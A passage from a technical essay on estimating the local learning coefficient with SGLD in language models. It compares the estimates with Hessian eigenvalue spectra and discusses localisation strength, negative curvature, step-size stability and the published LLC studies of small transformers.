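| $(ab-1)^2$ at $a=b=1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| $a^2+b^4$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.002 |

With weak localisation, the estimator reflects the higher-order terms that the Hessian does not capture. The estimate of 0.43 in the last row approaches 0.5 only slowly as $n$ grows, because of the logarithm in the volume. With strong localisation, the samples stay so close to $w^*$ that the higher-order terms hardly matter, and the estimates rank the losses in the wrong order.

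Strong localisation also makes the estimate depend on how the weights are scaled. At $a=2$, $b=\tfrac12$, the estimate for $(ab-1)^2$ with the settings in the last column is about 0.32 instead of 0.23, although the function and the LLC are the same. Furman and Lau found that the estimate for a small ReLU network stayed constant when they rescaled two adjacent layers over eight orders of magnitude, but they gave each layer a step size matched to the rescaling, which would be harder to do in a transformer.

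### What would the 70-billion-parameter spectrum imply?

Granziol's Ritz values for the 70-billion-parameter model can illustrate which eigenvalues would matter. If $n\beta/\gamma$ is 0.1, the threshold is 10, roughly twice that in the small transformer. The table applies the quadratic formula to the published Ritz values and weights, rather than reporting a measured LLC. It omits the negative outliers because the formula doesn't apply to them.

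| Text | Contribution of the positive outliers | Contribution of the spike near zero |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 13 | 51 million |
| News | 11 | 3,900 |

The steep positive directions add about ten to the estimate in each run, because each eigenvalue adds at most 1/2 however large it is. The spike adds hundreds of times as much as they do in one run and millions of times as much in the other. Rounding alone could have shifted the spike by about 0.01, which would change its contribution by 35 million, so we can't tell from these runs whether the estimate should be a few thousand or tens of millions.

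Even the exact average of the spike's eigenvalues wouldn't determine its contribution to the count. If all of them were 0.0145, the value from the WikiText run, the spike would contribute 51 million. If 0.145% of them were 10 and the rest were zero, the average would be the same, but the spike would contribute 25 million. The count also depends on the settings. Halving the threshold would nearly double the spike's contribution and hardly change that of the outliers.

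Comparing LLC estimates between parts of a model is somewhat safer than relying on their absolute values. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee accurate estimates in transformers, but they expect components with higher estimates to have higher true LLCs. The order can be wrong when the spectra have different shapes. Suppose one attention head has 100 eigenvalues of 1,000, another has 10,000 eigenvalues of 1, and all their other eigenvalues are zero. With a quadratic loss, their LLCs are 50 and 5,000. At a threshold of 10, the estimates are about 50 and 455, which is the right order. At a threshold of 1,000, they are about 25 and 5, so the order is reversed. Repeating the comparison at several values of $\gamma$ would reveal this problem.

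### Negative curvature

The definition of the LLC assumes a local minimum, but the largest models have strongly negative eigenvalues on the text used to test them, and even much smaller models have some. At a saddle point, weights with a lower loss lie arbitrarily close to $w^*$. The volume $V(\varepsilon)$ then doesn't shrink to zero with $\varepsilon$, so the LLC isn't defined.

The estimator can still return a number. At the saddle $a=b=0$ of $(ab-1)^2$, the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. With a threshold of 10, the quadratic formula gives

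$$\frac12\Big(\frac{2}{12}-\frac{2}{8}\Big)\approx-0.04 .$$

The volume exponent at a minimum can't be negative, but Lau and colleagues list negative estimates as a known problem. These estimates can appear even at a real minimum if the sampler moves into a region with lower loss. A positive estimate doesn't show that the weights are at a minimum, because many small positive eigenvalues can outweigh a few negative ones.

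The formula has a finite answer only if every negative eigenvalue is smaller in magnitude than $\tau$. Otherwise the localisation term is too weak to confine the samples, and they move away until the loss is no longer quadratic. Granziol's WikiText run has an eigenvalue of about −82,222, so $\tau$ would have to exceed about 82,222. The largest positive eigenvalue, about 21,408, would then add at most about 0.1 to the estimate instead of 0.5. No choice of $\gamma$ would therefore both confine the sampler and count the steep positive directions properly.

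In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) offer a reason why estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be reliable even if the weights aren't at an exact minimum. They decompose the probabilities of token sequences into patterns of different strengths, called modes, much as a singular value decomposition splits a matrix. Dropping the weak modes gives a simplified distribution of text. They prove, under certain assumptions, that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below some threshold. The estimate then describes the loss on the simplified distribution, and the weights could be at a minimum of that loss without being at a minimum of the real one.

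In this account the inverse temperature acts as a resolution setting. The quadratic formula behaves the same way, since raising $n\beta$ lowers $\tau$ and includes smaller eigenvalues in the count. The argument is plausible for weak negative curvature caused by rare patterns in the text. It is harder to apply to an eigenvalue of −82,222, whose magnitude is thousands of times a typical threshold. Such an eigenvalue would affect the sampler unless it came from the small text sample or from text the model was no longer being trained on.

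### How the step size and the number of steps matter

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $h$, each SGLD step multiplies the displacement from $w^*$ by $1-\tfrac\epsilon2(n\beta h+\gamma)$, apart from the noise. The sampler is therefore stable only if $n\beta h+\gamma<4/\epsilon$, for the same reason that gradient descent is stable only if $h<2/\eta$. Close to this limit, the samples spread too widely and the estimate of the local learning coefficient is too high. If the steps are too small or too few, the samples don't spread far enough and the estimate is too low.

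When the spectrum is wide, a step size small enough to be stable in the sharpest directions is too small to spread the samples quickly along the flat ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model with $n\beta/\gamma=0.1$, the eigenvalue of 21,408 limits the step size so much that the samples would need about a thousand steps to spread out in the flat directions, which dominate the estimate. At the largest step size this limit allows, each step would increase the displacement along the eigenvector for −82,222 almost ninefold.

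The small-transformer experiment may have had a milder version of this problem. Lau and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 with $\gamma=100$ and $n\beta=21.7$, so their sampler is stable only for eigenvalues below about 180. Wang and colleagues found eigenvalues of up to about 5,000 while training a similar transformer. If Lau and colleagues' model also had eigenvalues in the thousands, the sampler overshot in those directions until the loss stopped being quadratic, and the estimate may be too high.

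Lau and colleagues recommend two checks. The average loss along the sampling path should level off, and samples from before it does should be discarded. The step size should also give an acceptance rate (the share of steps that a stricter sampler would accept) of 90–95%. They say to increase the step size if the rate is too low, but this must be a slip, because they also explain that a low rate means large numerical errors. These checks can show that the sampler works properly, but not that $\gamma$ is suitable. In the table of three losses, even a perfect sampler would return 0.16 for an LLC of 0.75.

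### LLC measurements in language models

Lau and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers, no MLPs and 3.4 million weights ten times on about 5 billion tokens, using different random seeds. The estimates were similar in all ten runs, which is good evidence that the measurement is reproducible. They were also a tiny fraction of the number of weights, but this is weaker evidence of degeneracy. With a threshold near 5, any direction with an eigenvalue well below that contributes little to the estimate, even if its curvature isn't zero.

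Hoogland and others (2024) tracked the LLC during the training of such two-layer transformers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, peaks and troughs in the LLC marked the boundaries between five stages. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases. Next it developed attention heads that attend to the previous token, then induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Finally, it converged. The LLC fell during the third stage, even though the loss curve showed no obvious change.

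Wang and colleagues then estimated the LLC of individual attention heads by sampling one head's weights at a time and keeping all other weights fixed. Clustering the heads using only the curves of their estimates during training grouped them by function. In the second layer, heads with higher final estimates had typically memorised more phrases, while heads with lower estimates followed simple rules such as closing brackets. When Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC on computer code instead of the training text, one of the two induction heads had a much higher estimate than the other, although their estimates had been nearly identical on ordinary text. Removing each head in turn confirmed that the head with the higher estimate on code mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

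These estimates are specific to a particular architecture, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the head does something simple in general. Lau and colleagues give an example with a single weight $w$, where the model's output is $w^8f_1+(1-w^8)f_2$. If the data come from $f_1$, the LLC at $w=1$ is 1/2. If they come from $f_2$, the LLC at $w=0$ is 1/16. These values hold even if $f_1$ is a simple function and $f_2$ is a table of random numbers.

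### Curvature in the same transformers

Wang and colleagues compared the LLC with three Hessian-based measures over the course of training:

| Measure | How they estimated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 100 text samples, 50 probes | Detected some stage boundaries, but missed the one between the second and third stages |
| Fisher trace | 30 samples of the model's own text, 5 probes | Similar to the Hessian trace but noisier |
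| Approximate Hessian rank | 3 text samples, 1 probe | Inconclusive |

The trace also partly separated the types of attention head, though its curves were less stable. After the induction heads formed, the LLC mostly stopped rising but the trace kept growing. Wang and colleagues interpret the differences as tentative evidence that the LLC contains information that the trace doesn't.

The late divergence may have a simpler explanation, based on the quadratic formula. If one eigenvalue grows from 1,000 to 5,000, the trace rises by 4,000, but with a threshold of 10 the LLC estimate rises by only 0.004. The trace and the LLC estimate can therefore diverge when a few outliers grow, even if the loss has no higher-order structure. Sharpness often increases during training, so this seems a likely cause, but confirming it would require the individual eigenvalues at each stage.

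A fairer comparison would count the eigenvalues above the same threshold. The rank measurements come closest to this, but their fixed threshold was 500, about a hundred times the one implied by Lau and colleagues' settings. Wang and colleagues chose 500 arbitrarily because they saw no clear gap in the spectrum. They also tried a threshold of 7% of the largest eigenvalue, which gave a different curve. Their polynomial method had to cover the range from −1,000 to 6,000, so it couldn't resolve small eigenvalues well.

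### Does the LLC estimate go beyond the Hessian?

There is a strong theoretical argument that the local learning coefficient (LLC) should capture structure that the Hessian spectrum misses. Older work on flat minima estimated complexity from the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is undefined when any eigenvalue is zero. Lau and colleagues point out that this approach is valid only for a very benign kind of degeneracy. SGLD also samples many points around $w^*$, so it can detect walls or curved valleys in the loss that the second derivatives at $w^*$ don't reveal. For the loss $a^2b^2$, whose Hessian is zero at the origin, SGLD with weak localisation recovers most of the LLC.

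But the settings researchers have used for language models limit this advantage. Strong localisation and a small $n\beta$ keep the samples close to $w^*$, where the quadratic formula is probably a good first approximation for most directions. The estimate would then mostly be a soft count of the eigenvalues above the threshold, or a multiple of the trace if nearly all the eigenvalues are below it. The size of the outliers makes the trace hard to interpret but doesn't affect a soft count, so the estimate could still be useful for tracking training.

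Results on compression don't settle the question. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends the minimum description length principle, which says to choose the model that gives the shortest description of the data, to singular models. It proves that the excess length of a certain code for data and weights depends on the local learning coefficient (LLC). In experiments on the Pythia models, LLC estimates correlated closely, and sometimes linearly, with how far the models could be compressed by quantisation, factorisation and other methods.

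A quadratic loss would produce a similar correlation for quantisation. Rounding each weight to a grid with spacing $s$ causes errors with variance $s^2/12$. If these errors are independent, the loss rises by about $s^2/24$ times the trace of the Hessian. When most of the curvature lies below the threshold, the LLC estimate is also proportional to the trace. Two models with the same trace would then have the same LLC estimate and the same loss increase from rounding, even if their true LLCs differed. Factorisation replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, which can change the weights by much more than rounding does, so the quadratic approximation may fail.

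The 3.4-million-weight transformer is small enough to compare the soft count directly with the LLC estimate. Lanczos runs with a few hundred steps and re-orthogonalisation could estimate the soft count at the sampler's $\tau$, at least for checkpoints whose negative eigenvalues are smaller than $\tau$ in magnitude. Any difference between the soft count and a well-converged LLC estimate would measure the part of the estimate that the Hessian does not capture.
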